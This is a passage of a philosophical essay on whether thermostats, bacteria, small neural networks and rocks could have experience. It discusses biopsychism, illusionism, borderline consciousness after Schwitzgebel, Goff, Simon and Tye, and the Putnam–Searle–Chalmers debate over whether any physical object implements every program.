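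Arthur Reber and František Baluška defend the "cellular basis of consciousness", which holds that life and sentience began together. They argue that an organism without feeling could have only fixed reflexes, and that the earliest cells needed flexible behaviour to survive in a changing environment. They cite learning, memory and chemical communication in bacteria as evidence. They suggest electrically excitable membranes, the cell's internal skeleton and certain proteins as possible physical bases of feeling.

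Thompson asks why flexible behaviour should require feeling. Reber and Baluška's most interesting evidence is that some anaesthetics that make people unconscious also stop certain single-celled organisms from responding. However, anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, and a drug that only blocked a cell's sensors would also stop it from responding.

Other biologists restrict sentience to animals, usually because animals have nervous systems. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka point out that people evaluate stimuli and coordinate movements unconsciously, so these abilities in bacteria are not evidence of feeling. Thompson answers that a person's unconscious adjustments take place within a conscious creature, so they do not show that a bacterium lacks feeling. Both points seem right, so it remains unclear whether bacteria feel. Thompson once favoured the animals-only view himself but no longer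 finds his reasons compelling, partly because electrical signalling is common in cells that are not neurons.

Thompson adds that a panpsychist could accept biopsychism as an account of which things are subjects. On this view, particles would have elementary experience, but only self-producing things would have experience as wholes, so a thermostat would not.

### Illusionism

Illusionists, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, deny that anyone has experience as philosophers usually define it, with private, non-physical qualities. They accept that people see colours and suffer pain, and want to explain why people believe that seeing and suffering involve such qualities.

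According to Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of where the limbs are. Because this model leaves out the physical mechanism, it represents attention as something ethereal, which people call consciousness.

If illusionism is true, neither thermostats nor humans have experience in the philosophers' sense, and the question becomes which systems have the illusion of it. Thermostats and bacteria have no model of their own attention, and snails probably don't either. But a snail could have states that function much like pain, and illusionism alone does not settle whether those states matter morally.

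Many people find illusionism impossible to believe because nothing seems more certain to them than their own experience. Illusionists reply that this certainty is part of what they are trying to explain.

### The small network argument

Herzog and colleagues objected that very small networks can meet the criteria of many theories. They gave several examples:

- Two neurons that send signals to each other are enough for recurrent processing.
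- Three connected neurons that fire together are enough for synchrony, which some theorists consider the basis of consciousness.
- Seven neurons are enough for a competition in which the winner forms a stable loop with its inputs. Three neurons receive the inputs, three compete and one regulates the process.
- Two neurons are enough for a theory based on the loop between perception and action. One senses and the other acts, as in a thermostat.
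- Nine neurons in three loosely connected groups are enough for a high score on a measure of complexity that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998.

In the nine-neuron example, each neuron has 2ᵖ possible states, so its state carries *p* bits of information. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, and on each later bit in half the time of the one before. The total is 200(1 − 2⁻ᵖ) milliseconds, so in theory they can agree on any amount of information in less than 200 milliseconds. The example is weaker than the two-neuron loop because it depends on this repeated halving, which real neurons could not keep up.

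Herzog and colleagues considered several ways to strengthen the criteria. One is to require a large number of neurons, but ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three. Another is to require attention, but adding a small group of neurons might be enough to meet that requirement. Requiring cognition does not obviously help either, since a basic calculator can find the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without being conscious.

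Doerig and colleagues extended the argument to two leading theories, global workspace theory and higher-order thought theory. Two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent centre would meet the workspace criterion, taken literally. If a higher-order thought is just one stage of processing that represents another, any two-stage computer program would have conscious states.

These examples refute a criterion only if the small networks are not conscious. Herzog and colleagues did not prove this, but relied on people's unwillingness to call such networks conscious. A defender of the input–output thesis can accept that two neurons have a little experience. According to Herzog and colleagues, Lamme accepts almost vanishing consciousness in small networks. The argument still shows that anyone who denies experience to a thermostat needs a more demanding criterion than these.

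### Consciousness in unconventional bodies

In *Brains and Where Else?*, Rouleau and Levin concluded that most of the popular theories of consciousness they examined describe functions that also occur outside brains. They think researchers focus on brains mainly out of convention and a lack of imagination. According to a reader's comment on SelfAwarePatterns' *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism*, they replace a theory's words about neurons with generic terms and see whether the theory still works.

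One of their examples is the liver, whose cells exchange signals and respond to the state of the body. The two call their position a kind of panpsychism, although they start from what cells and tissues do, not from the inner nature of particles. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin argues that the right question about a system's consciousness is "what kind and how much", not whether it has any.

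Rouleau and Levin are right that a theory of what brains do cannot exclude a liver merely because it is not a brain. But a liver can fit the theory's description without being conscious. A criterion that is too easy for two neurons to meet may also be too easy for a liver to meet.

### The specificity problem

A theorist can exclude livers and tiny networks by describing the mechanism of consciousness in more detail. Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues, for example, linked consciousness to rhythmic activity between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Thermostats lack both structures, but so do snails, and the theory doesn't explain why other structures could not perform the same function.

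Doerig and colleagues compare explaining consciousness by the brain's anatomy to explaining Microsoft Word by describing a Windows computer. A Windows computer can run Word, but so can a Mac. The paper also describes a person who lived a normal life and had no cognitive problems, although a scan showed greatly reduced brain volume. A theory that depends on the usual anatomy would have trouble explaining this case.

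Before anyone can apply a theory of consciousness to animals or machines, they have to decide how much of the human detail matters. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this the "specificity problem". A loose description of a global workspace might fit an office computer network, while a strict one would fit only human brains. Experiments on people cannot easily settle which description is right, because people fit both.

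Functionalism alone does not settle which systems are conscious. As Godfrey-Smith (2023) explains, an invertebrate or an ordinary computer has only some of the functions of a human brain, and scientists do not yet know which functions are essential for consciousness.

### Ways to exclude the thermostat

One reply is that a theory's criterion applies only to systems that already have many other abilities. SelfAwarePatterns suggests that a workspace theorist could say this about a computer network, which has no body with senses and actions, no memory of past events and no imagination. Requiring these abilities excludes thermostats, and a network that had them all would probably need far more than nine neurons. But each added requirement also excludes more animals. A snail may not be conscious if consciousness requires imagination, but a thermostat comes close to qualifying again if only sensing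 and acting are required. The reply therefore works only if there is a good reason for choosing some abilities over others. Without one, as Doerig and colleagues point out, the additions may explain more than the original theory does.

Requiring life or metabolism for consciousness excludes every ordinary thermostat, however complicated its circuits, but not a bacterium or the liver that Rouleau and Levin discuss, which consists of living cells. To exclude those too, a theorist must add another condition, such as bringing together signals from the body and the world, as Seth suggests. The requirement also needs independent support, since anyone who adds it only because thermostats seem unconscious is assuming the conclusion.

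The most modest reply is that a theory fitted to humans does not extend to very different systems. Seth says that many theories describe how consciousness might work in systems people already believe are conscious, without giving conditions that would be sufficient for consciousness in any system. Turning a key can start a car, but only because the car has an engine. Similarly, broadcasting may determine whether someone sees or misses an image when their brain already has everything else it needs, but may not be enough to make a network of a few neurons conscious. Workspace theorists can therefore use very simple models without believing that the models are conscious. For instance, *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) used a highly simplified network to study why people fail to notice obvious but irrelevant things.

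This reply defeats the argument that a successful theory of human consciousness would make a thermostat conscious, but it does not show that the thermostat is unconscious. It also means that failing to find a workspace in a snail does not, by itself, give a workspace theorist good reason to conclude that the snail feels nothing.

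## Whether there is a line between conscious and non-conscious systems

Most views of consciousness imply that some things have experience and others do not, so experience must begin somewhere between them. The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford argued in 1874 that no starting point is credible, and concluded that something like experience accompanies all matter. Philosophers now treat this as a problem about vagueness, and disagree about whether a creature could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious.

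### Clifford's argument from evolution

Clifford, in *Body and Mind with Other Essays*, described two routes a signal can take from the eye to the hand. The short route produces movements people make without thinking. The long route, which he called the "loop-line", passes through the cerebral hemispheres and makes deliberation possible. A cat sends more of its signals along the short route than a person does, and simpler animals have even less of the loop-line. Clifford thought that animals' consciousness differs from ours in the same way their brains do.

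His argument runs as follows:

1. People are conscious, and so are the animals most like them.
2. Consciousness is entirely different from any physical fact.
3. Evolution does not make enormous jumps, and nobody can name a point in the line of descent at which something so different first appeared.
4. So even an amoeba has something of the same nature as human consciousness, though far simpler.
5. Living matter arose from non-living matter by continuous physical processes.
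6. So every motion of matter comes with something of this nature.

Clifford thought we had to assume this "in order to save continuity in our belief". Whatever accompanies a moving molecule would be extremely simple, just as its motion is extremely simple compared with a brain's activity.

The argument depends heavily on step 2. Clifford believed that mental and physical facts run in parallel without affecting one another. If so, evolution could not have built experience out of physical parts, and experience must either have appeared from nowhere or have been there all along. But someone who thinks experience is a kind of physical organisation can say it developed gradually, like other features of animals. Step 3 also needs more support than Clifford gave it, because an event can have a definite date even if nobody can identify it, as with the death of the last mammoth.

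Clifford thought that only systems organised like a brain have minds. In such a system, signals run along definite channels, and signals that occur together become linked, so that one later calls up the other. He therefore denied that the part of the universe around us is a vast conscious brain. An ordinary thermostat forms no such links, so by his standard it would contain the raw material of a mind but would not have one.

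### Removing one neuron at a time

Evolution changes many things at once, so the problem is clearer in a simpler series. Suppose a surgeon could remove neurons from a conscious person's brain one at a time while machines kept the rest alive.

1. The whole brain is conscious.
2. Removing a single neuron never turns a conscious brain into one that is not conscious.
3. So the brain is still conscious when only one neuron is left.

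Replacing "neuron" with "particle" would extend the series down to a single electron. Each removal seems too small to matter, yet it is hard to believe that an electron is conscious.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, no generation of Italians spoke Latin to children who answered in Italian, yet the two are different languages. These examples show that every step in an argument can look safe and the conclusion can still be false.

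The argument also works in reverse. If a single neuron has no experience, and adding one neuron never creates experience, then a whole human brain has none. A panpsychist can reply that people are certain of their own experience but not of a neuron's lack of it, so only the argument that starts from the whole brain has a secure first premise. This reply is reasonable, but that argument also depends on the premise that removing one neuron never ends experience, and the same kind of premise fails for heaps.

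### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, set out four possible answers to the question of which systems are conscious. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line, or there are borderline cases. He argued that these cover every possibility. Each answer amounts to denying one of four statements that most people would accept:

| Answer | Statement it denies |
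|---|---|
| Nothing is conscious | Human beings are conscious. |
| Everything is conscious | An electron is not conscious. |
| There is a sharp line | No single tiny change makes the difference between a conscious thing and one that is not. |
| There are borderline cases | Everything is either definitely conscious or definitely not. |

The four statements cannot all be true. If a series of tiny changes leads from a human being to an electron, and every object in the series is either definitely conscious or definitely not, then one of the changes must turn a conscious object into a non-conscious one.

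Schwitzgebel calls the second answer panpsychism, but he means the strongest form of it, on which every plant, computer and sponge has experience as a whole. The input–output thesis puts the boundary between things that turn inputs into outputs and things that do not. That boundary must also be either sharp or blurred, so the thesis is not a fifth answer.

Denying that anything is conscious only postpones the problem. Illusionists reject experience as philosophers usually define it, but most would accept that an awake person has some ordinary psychological property that a stone lacks. Schwitzgebel pointed out that they then have to say whether this property has a sharp boundary.

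### The case against borderline experience

Many philosophers think that consciousness is like a lamp, which can be bright or dim but is always either on or off. An experience may be faint or confused, but it is still an experience, and there seems to be nothing between having one and having none.

Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, used this thought to argue for panpsychism. He addressed property dualists, who hold that experience is a non-physical property of physical things. Many of them argue that zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without experience, are conceivable and therefore possible, so experience must be something more than the physical facts.

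Goff also assumed that vagueness belongs to language and not to the world. "Tall", for example, could mean at least six feet tall, at least six feet one, or many other precise things, and nobody has chosen between them. A man just over six feet tall has an exact height, but the word "tall" isn't precise enough to settle whether it applies to him.

In a reply to Goff, the philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *What Is Acquaintance with Consciousness?*, summarised his argument in three steps:

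1. These dualists must accept that the concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is.
2. If it does, the concept is not vague.
3. So these dualists should be panpsychists.

Without step 1, physicalists could explain zombies away. If people did not know what "consciousness" refers to, it might refer to a brain process, and their ignorance might be the only reason they can imagine zombies. Step 2 follows if anyone who fully understands a vague word can find its possible precise meanings. Goff could find none for "has an inner life". Someone could choose an exact level of intelligence or self-awareness, but that would be a different concept.

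To argue for panpsychism, Goff imagined God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt by adjusting one particle at a time. If she is conscious, the salt is not, and there are no borderline cases, then a slight adjustment to one particle must have ended her experience. Goff found it deeply implausible that the laws of nature are so precise. He concluded that dualists who deny borderline cases should regard every macroscopic object as conscious, which would include thermostats.

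Few people accept all the assumptions that this conclusion needs. A physicalist can reject the claim that our concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is, and a dualist can accept very precise laws or vagueness in the world itself. Perkins similarly concluded in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception* that physicalism can allow borderline consciousness but some versions of dualism cannot. In Goff's own 2024 proposal, a new subject appears only when certain physical conditions hold, so not every large object is conscious, and the conditions need a limit, whether exact or blurred.

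#### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, needed a weaker assumption than Goff did. He required only that zombies are conceivable, which many physicalists accept, and not that they are possible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For every borderline case, there is some description that would show a sufficiently competent speaker why it is borderline.
2. Because zombies are conceivable, any purely physical description could, as far as anyone can tell from the description, apply to something that definitely has no experience.
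3. So no purely physical description can show why something is a borderline case of consciousness.
4. No description in terms of experience can show this either.
5. So there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

A man's height of five feet ten explains why he is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of ordinary-sized European men. Simon argued that no comparable fact could explain why something is a borderline case of "conscious". Suppose that someone gradually moved a brain's neurons apart, using tiny devices to keep them in contact. No amount of knowledge about the distances and signals would settle whether the brain was definitely conscious, definitely not, or neither.

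Descriptions of what an experience is like may not show whether there is a line. A person falling asleep, or listening to ever quieter tones, may not know whether they are still having an experience, even if it ends at a definite moment.

Step 4 is weaker than the rest of the argument. Simon supported it by examining the main suggestions in the literature, but he acknowledged having no general principle to exclude every other description. He also allowed that people might one day develop a vocabulary that makes borderline cases understandable. In particular, he accepted a possible exception if Russellian monism is true, because concepts of matter's inner nature might supply the missing description. Many panpsychists are Russellian monists, so they cannot simply use his argument to rule out borderline consciousness.

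If the argument succeeds, it is a problem for physicalists. Their theories define consciousness in vague terms, such as information that is widely available in the brain. If consciousness has no borderline cases, these definitions can only be approximately correct.

#### Tye's sharp element in matter

The philosopher Michael Tye once defended the view that consciousness can be vague. In 1996 he gave the example of a tone that fades until the listener cannot tell whether there is still a sound. In his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he rejected the example, saying that the listener is conscious throughout and ends up hearing silence.

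In the book, Tye tried to resolve a conflict between two claims. If consciousness depends on complex physical states, it should have borderline cases, because those states do. But Tye thought that nobody can conceive of a borderline case of consciousness, and that the best explanation is that there are none. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he responded by distinguishing ordinary consciousness from what he called "consciousness*", a bare feeling that has no content, does not come in degrees, and is present in all the basic constituents of matter.

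A person's brain acquires consciousness* from its particles when it represents something in a way that is ready to guide action and thought. What the brain represents, such as the redness of a tomato, determines what the experience is like. Rocks and trees have no such representations, so they have no experience as wholes. Tye compared this with a play whose acts are all elegant. Whether the whole play is elegant depends on how the acts fit together.

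Tye's theory does not clearly avoid the problem. He admitted that it can be vague whether a state is ready to guide action and thought. If it is then also vague whether the creature is conscious, borderline cases return. If instead consciousness* always either passes to the whole or does not, a gradual series has a sharp line in it, and the line's position seems arbitrary. The reviewer objected that Tye had rejected other theories for the same kind of arbitrariness.

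### The case for borderline experience

Schwitzgebel compared consciousness to baldness. Some men are bald, some are not, and some are in between. Baldness depends on how many hairs a man has and how long and thick they are, all of which vary by degree, and no exact number of hairs separates bald from not bald.

He argued that most naturalistic theories, which explain consciousness by ordinary biological or functional processes, base it on properties that come in degrees. Workspace theory, for example, does not specify exactly how many brain processes must have access to information, or for how long. Other researchers connect consciousness with flexible learning, and animals vary in how flexibly they learn and how long they remember. Even having a brain is a matter of degree, because some nervous systems are only slightly centralised. If a creature is conscious when it has enough of some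 such property, there will probably be creatures that neither clearly have enough nor clearly lack it.

Integrated information theory is an exception, because its rule for which systems are conscious is exact.

Borderline consciousness is different from faint or confused consciousness. A person who has just woken up and does not know where they are is definitely having an experience. So is someone who imagines a speckled hen without imagining a particular number of speckles. The idea of borderline consciousness also differs from Tomasik's idea that everything is conscious to some degree, since an electron can be definitely not conscious even if a snail is a borderline case.

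#### Whether anyone can imagine it

Schwitzgebel argued that the difficulty of imagining borderline consciousness proves little about whether it exists. He agreed that it is easy to imagine a snail feeling something or feeling nothing, but hard to imagine it being somewhere in between. But when we try to imagine what a borderline state would be like, we imagine a state that is definitely like something, and so is not borderline. He compared this to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald ones, which would fail however many borderline cases there were.

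He also compared borderline consciousness to imaginary numbers. A child may object that nobody can count 3*i* sheep, where *i* is the square root of −1. The child is right about sheep, but imaginary numbers are consistent and physicists use them. He argued that borderline consciousness likewise involves no contradiction, unlike a four-sided triangle.

The review of Tye's book makes a similar point using an idea from Thomas Nagel. To imagine an experience from the inside, people put themselves in a state that resembles it. An accurate attempt to imagine a borderline experience this way might itself be only a borderline experience, so it would never provide a clear example.

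The philosopher Michael Antony argued that nobody fully understands a vague concept unless they can conceive of its borderline cases. Schwitzgebel replied that people can use a concept successfully without fully understanding it. People in 1500 could talk about gold and living things, but they might well have thought that gold had borderline cases and life had none, when the reverse is closer to the truth. Tye resisted the comparison with life because he thought accepting it would mean that experience never existed, just as vital forces never did. The reviewer answered that people might be right that experience exists and wrong only to think it is non-physical and has a sharp boundary.

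Another objection is that one bald man can be closer to the borderline than another, but every conscious state seems to be fully conscious. Schwitzgebel pointed out that some vague concepts work like this. Cars, buses and bicycles are all plainly vehicles, and none seems closer to the borderline than the others. But there are still borderline vehicles, such as a motor home with its wheels off or a piece of cardboard used as a sled.

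These replies answer the objection from imagination but do not show that borderline cases exist. To argue that they do, Schwitzgebel relied on the gradual physical basis of consciousness and on the difficulties of the other three answers. He suggested looking for borderline cases in snails, fetuses and people going under anaesthesia, among other places. Masking experiments may provide others. Most people see an image shown for 200 milliseconds before another covers it, and most miss one shown for 30. At durations in between, people are often unsure whether they saw anything, and in some of these cases there may be no definite answer. He did not claim to have confirmed any of these examples.

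Schwitzgebel's argument is persuasive for someone who thinks that consciousness consists in a physical property that comes in degrees. It is less persuasive for a dualist, who can say that a precise law links a gradual change in the brain to a sharp change in experience. He accepted that a reader certain that there are no borderline cases of consciousness could reject the naturalistic theories instead.

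### Whether experience could begin suddenly

Consciousness might appear suddenly when a brain becomes complex enough, just as water can cool for a long time without changing much and then turn to ice. Complexity would still vary by degrees, but there would be a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious brains.

Water passes through intermediate states as it turns to ice, so freezing is an imperfect example of a sharp line. A line with no borderline cases would need a change with no intermediate state, even for a thousandth of a second, and ordinary brain processes do not change that abruptly.

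When water freezes, many of its properties change at once. Ice can support a coin, for example, and can be cut into blocks. Schwitzgebel argued that if experience began the way water freezes, researchers should find many abilities and brain processes changing together whenever it began. Waking up does involve sudden changes, but it is not always the start of experience, because people dream. They report dreams from both REM and non-REM sleep, though REM dreams tend to be longer and more complex. Anaesthesia produces several intermediate states, and some people appear to have experiences while under it. Animals' abilities fall roughly along a continuum, and nobody has found a moment in fetal development when everything changes.

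A defender of the sharp line can reply that experience may begin suddenly even if nothing else does. Schwitzgebel thought this would make experience almost irrelevant to memory, attention and behaviour, and would disconnect it from the evidence scientists use to study it. These are serious problems for most naturalists, but they do not prove that there is no sharp line, since a line with so few effects would be very hard to detect.

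Studies have found that some brain processes change suddenly when a person becomes conscious of something, and Dehaene regards such sudden transitions as typical. Borderline cases could still exist unless the transition is sharp every time and in every creature.

#### A very small beginning

Experience may begin sharply but with hardly any content. Schwitzgebel called this the "luminous penny" view, because having one penny is definitely different from having none but makes almost no difference to what a person can buy. He illustrated it with a visual field that shrinks to a small grey dot and then disappears. Little else would have to change when the dot vanished, so this view fits the evidence better than the comparison with freezing.

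It is harder to say which animal has only the dot. A lizard has good eyesight, so if it is conscious, its experience is probably fairly detailed. The same goes for ants and snails. Schwitzgebel argued that this reasoning leads towards the simplest possible sensory systems, and noted that similar reasoning led Chalmers to consider whether a thermostat could be conscious.

This part of the boundary problem favours the input–output thesis most, but it depends on experience being about as rich as perception. Unconscious perception in people suggests that the two can differ, so an animal might detect many things and experience very few of them. Schwitzgebel found this odd in the case of a lizard, but it is possible. Someone who accepts borderline cases also does not need a smallest experience.

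### Why panpsychism faces the same choice

Panpsychists don't have to say when experience first appeared, because they think it was always there. But they still have to say which combinations of particles are subjects of experience. If an electron has experience, a pair of electrons may or may not have an experience of its own, and the same question arises for every larger group.

One answer is that every set of particles is conscious, however widely scattered. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles. If *N* is their number, each particle belongs to 2ᴺ⁻¹ sets, because every other particle can be either in or out. Schwitzgebel put the result at perhaps 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹. A particle in someone's brain would belong to that many conscious systems, including one made up of that particle, the person's left ear and a few atoms in another galaxy.

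Few panpsychists want to accept this. Schwitzgebel suggested that Luke Roelofs might, but Roelofs also distinguishes "intelligent subjects", roughly the things people ordinarily consider conscious, and admits this term is vague. The same choice between a sharp line and a grey area then arises for intelligent subjects.

Most panpsychists think a brain is a subject of experience but a table is not. Suppose a surgeon removes particles from a brain one at a time. Either a single removal ends the person's experience, or there are borderline subjects. The particles' own experience does not help decide which, because they have it before and after every removal.

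A panpsychist who accepts that there can be borderline subjects loses one reason for panpsychism. If it can be indefinite whether a brain is a subject, it is less clear why it could not also be indefinite whether an animal has experience in a world where particles have none. Other arguments for panpsychism, such as the one from the inner nature of matter, do not depend on this point.

### What the series implies for thermostats

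The series argument proves that people have to give up at least one of four attractive statements, but it doesn't establish which one. To conclude from it that a thermostat is conscious, someone would have to reject both sharp lines and borderline cases, accept that human beings are conscious, and apply the reasoning to whole objects, not only their particles. The same reasoning would make rocks and pillars of salt conscious too, so the conclusion would not depend on a system having inputs and outputs.

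A series of small changes can connect any two material objects. A person who speaks French could become a thermostat or a cloud, particle by particle. If such a series were evidence that the thermostat is conscious, it would also be evidence that the thermostat can speak French.

The existence of borderline cases does not make a thermostat any more likely to be conscious. Suppose consciousness depends on a property that comes in degrees. A creature with very little of it is definitely not conscious, one with a great deal definitely is, and those in between are borderline. A thermostat's place on this scale depends on what the property is. On workspace theory, it would be at the very bottom. If consciousness required only telling stimuli apart and acting on the result, a thermostat might be borderline or even clearly conscious. The lack of a sharp line is not evidence about which property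 matters, so researchers would need to find that evidence elsewhere.

People can also easily mistake their own ignorance about a system for evidence that it is a borderline case. They may be unsure whether an earthworm is conscious because there is no definite answer, or because there is one and they do not know it. The same is true of a thermostat, and people could be unsure about it even if it definitely had no experience.

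## What counts as a system with inputs and outputs

A thermostat's case is only one of several places to draw the boundary of a system. The metal strip inside the case also has an input, the temperature, and an output, the position of its tip. The thermostat, the heater and the room together form a larger system, which takes in electricity and loses heat through the walls. Anyone who claims that every system with inputs and outputs has experience needs a rule for deciding which of these count.

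If an input is anything that affects a system and an output is anything the system affects, then every rock has both, since rocks absorb and release heat. A rock would also qualify under a stricter rule that different inputs must produce different outputs, because it gives off more heat after a day in the sun than after a day in the shade. In a more exact approach, taken from the theory of computation, inputs and outputs belong to a program, and a physical object has them if it runs that program. In the late 1980s and 1990, two philosophers argued that this approach leads to the absurd result that a rock or a wall runs practically any program.

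### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam published his version in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He used finite-state automata, which are simple abstract machines defined by a list of states and rules for which state follows which. The automaton in his example always alternates between two states, A and B.

Suppose someone watches a rock for four minutes. According to Putnam, its exact physical condition never repeats, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. Let s1 be the range of conditions that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the range in the second, and so on. The observer can then label them:

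| Minute | Physical state of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A |
| 2 | s2 | B |
| 3 | s3 | A |
| 4 | s4 | B |

State A now means "s1 or s3", and state B means "s2 or s4". With these labels, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. The same method works for other automata. For one that goes through A, B, C, C, the observer would label both s3 and s4 C. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object runs every automaton of this kind.

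If running the right program were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind. Putnam did not believe that rocks have minds, so he took his result as a reason to reject computational theories of mind. Someone else could keep the computational theory and accept an extreme form of panpsychism.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, did not rely on the objection that "s1 or s3" is not a real state of the rock, because he saw no objective difference between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

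### Searle's wall

In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone interprets it that way. He contrasted computers with carburettors and thermostats, which people define by their physical effects. Trained pigeons could in principle run a computer program, but nobody could build a carburettor out of them.

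This contrast helps the input–output thesis, because its defenders can describe a thermostat in terms of temperature and electric current without mentioning a program. The contrast is also hard to reconcile with Searle's later claim that something is a thermostat only to someone who can use it or interpret it as one.

### Programs with real inputs

Putnam's basic result concerns automata without inputs. Nothing outside such an automaton affects its next state, so it follows a fixed path until it enters a loop. Putnam accepted that the result does not extend to every automaton with inputs and outputs. To run one of these, an object must at least be able to receive the right kind of input and produce the right kind of output, so a rock does not run a program that answers typed questions.

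Putnam therefore made a more limited claim, that any object with the right output for every input runs every automaton with the same pattern of inputs and outputs. Chalmers illustrated this with two programs. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam was right, a device that runs the simple program also runs the complicated one.

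That would be a serious problem for functionalism, because what happens between input and output would no longer matter. It would not be a problem for the input–output thesis, under which what happens in between already doesn't matter.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answered that Putnam's labels describe only one run. An object runs a program only if it would also have followed the program's rules had things gone differently. If a cloud had passed over the rock in the third minute, the rock might have entered a condition that has no label. Programs also have rules for states that never come up in a particular run, and we can't tell from the rock's actual history whether it would follow those rules.

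This requirement alone does not defeat Putnam's argument, as Chalmers himself showed. He imagined an object with a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position it is in. Suppose an automaton has four states, with A and B leading to each other and C and D leading to each other. When the dial is at 1, the observer labels the successive clock states A, B, A, B. When it is at 2, the labels are C, D, C, D. If the dial is actually at 1, the object would still have gone through C, D, C, D had the dial been at 2, so the labels are also right about what would have happened.

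An observer can find labels like these for any automaton without inputs. Chalmers thought most physical objects probably contain a clock and a dial. In a rock, radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on the surface as the dial.

Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. A wind-up toy can go through a fixed series of states, but a person would have acted differently if the world had been different. Inputs add this kind of branching, which is missing from a clock that ticks the same way whatever happens. But an object with a dial and a separate record of every input it receives still runs every automaton that matches its outputs. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but thought we probably had to accept it for simple automata.

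David Chalmers argued that an object runs a program only if the object's parts match the program's parts. In what he called a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of smaller states, like the contents of all the cells in a computer's memory. The rules specify how each item on the list depends on the others. To run the program, an object must have a separate region for each item, and these regions must affect one another as the rules require.

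An object could still meet this condition artificially if every region recorded the earlier states of all the regions. But with only three regions, the records would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. An object that imitated a brain this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

This reply defeats Searle's wall example, because the wall's molecules almost certainly do not affect one another in the way the parts of WordStar do. Chalmers admitted that his definition is imperfect. It would count the impossibly large imitation as a real case, and it may wrongly exclude computers that move data from one part of memory to another.

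Using Chalmers's definition in a theory of experience raises a further objection. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could change what the system experiences. That seems unlikely, yet on Chalmers's definition it could change which program the system runs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same series of states as a given automaton does on a particular run. If experience depended only on that series, a rock would have whatever experience the automaton has on that run.

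Chalmers still seems right that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. A calculator that shows 4 for every sum has not added anything when someone enters 2 + 2. Whether experience depends on running a program is a separate question.

### The programs a rock does run

Chalmers accepted that every object runs a program with one state and that most run one with two. This is harmless if consciousness requires a very complex program, but the input–output thesis sets no minimum. A rock and a thermostat can be described in much the same way:

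| | Input | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room is cold or warm | The switch is closed or open | The heater is on or off |
| Rock | The sun is shining or it is not | The rock is warm or cool | It gives off more heat or less |

The description of the rock is also right about what would have happened otherwise, since without sunshine the rock would have stayed cool. The rock therefore passes Chalmers's test for this program, as the thermostat does.

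A thermostat differs from many other physical systems in that it switches abruptly, uses a small change to control a much larger flow of energy, and affects its own later input by warming the room. A defender of the thesis could make one of these features part of the definition of a system with inputs and outputs, but would then have to explain why that feature matters to experience.

### Percy's three kinds of arbitrariness

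Even if physical organisation settles which programs an object can run, it may run many at once. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, a draft paper, described three choices that people make when they say which program an object is running:

- They choose a boundary. Suppose a laptop displays a maths question, and a robot reads the screen and speaks the answer to a blind user. The user may treat the laptop and robot as one system, while an engineer treats them as two.
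- They choose inputs and outputs. A grandfather clock divides twelve hours into twelve equal parts for someone who watches the hour hand pass the numbers. It divides them into eleven equal parts for someone who watches for the two hands to overlap.
- They choose what the states mean. The output "100" means one hundred in decimal notation and four in binary.

People usually decide what counts as an object's inputs and outputs according to what they want the object to do. Percy argued that experience cannot depend on an observer in this way. If it did, one person could make another unconscious by interpreting the other's brain differently. The observer's own experience would also need an explanation.

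Percy mainly criticized theories on which running the right program produces consciousness. Three claims make these theories attractive: the program helps explain what a conscious being does, any suitable material can run it, and only a modest number of things run it. He argued that every theory he examined has to weaken at least one of these claims, and he called this a trilemma.

The choice of meaning is the easiest problem, because a theorist can say that only the pattern of causes and effects matters. The choice of inputs and outputs is less of a problem if consciousness requires a complex program. Percy argued that a large object need not contain every pattern, as many people assume it must. A billion grains of sand on a flat surface can lie in a huge number of arrangements but can do very little, because each grain falls once and then stays put. Complex causal organisation may therefore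 be rare, but nobody can check which objects have the right kind until theorists say exactly what to look for.

Deciding where a system begins and ends is the hardest problem. A theorist could look for a natural physical edge, perhaps in the shape of an electromagnetic field, but then consciousness would depend on the system's material after all. If every boundary counts, a great many systems are conscious. A river may not run the right program, but Percy argued that a person and a river together do, because the person already runs it.

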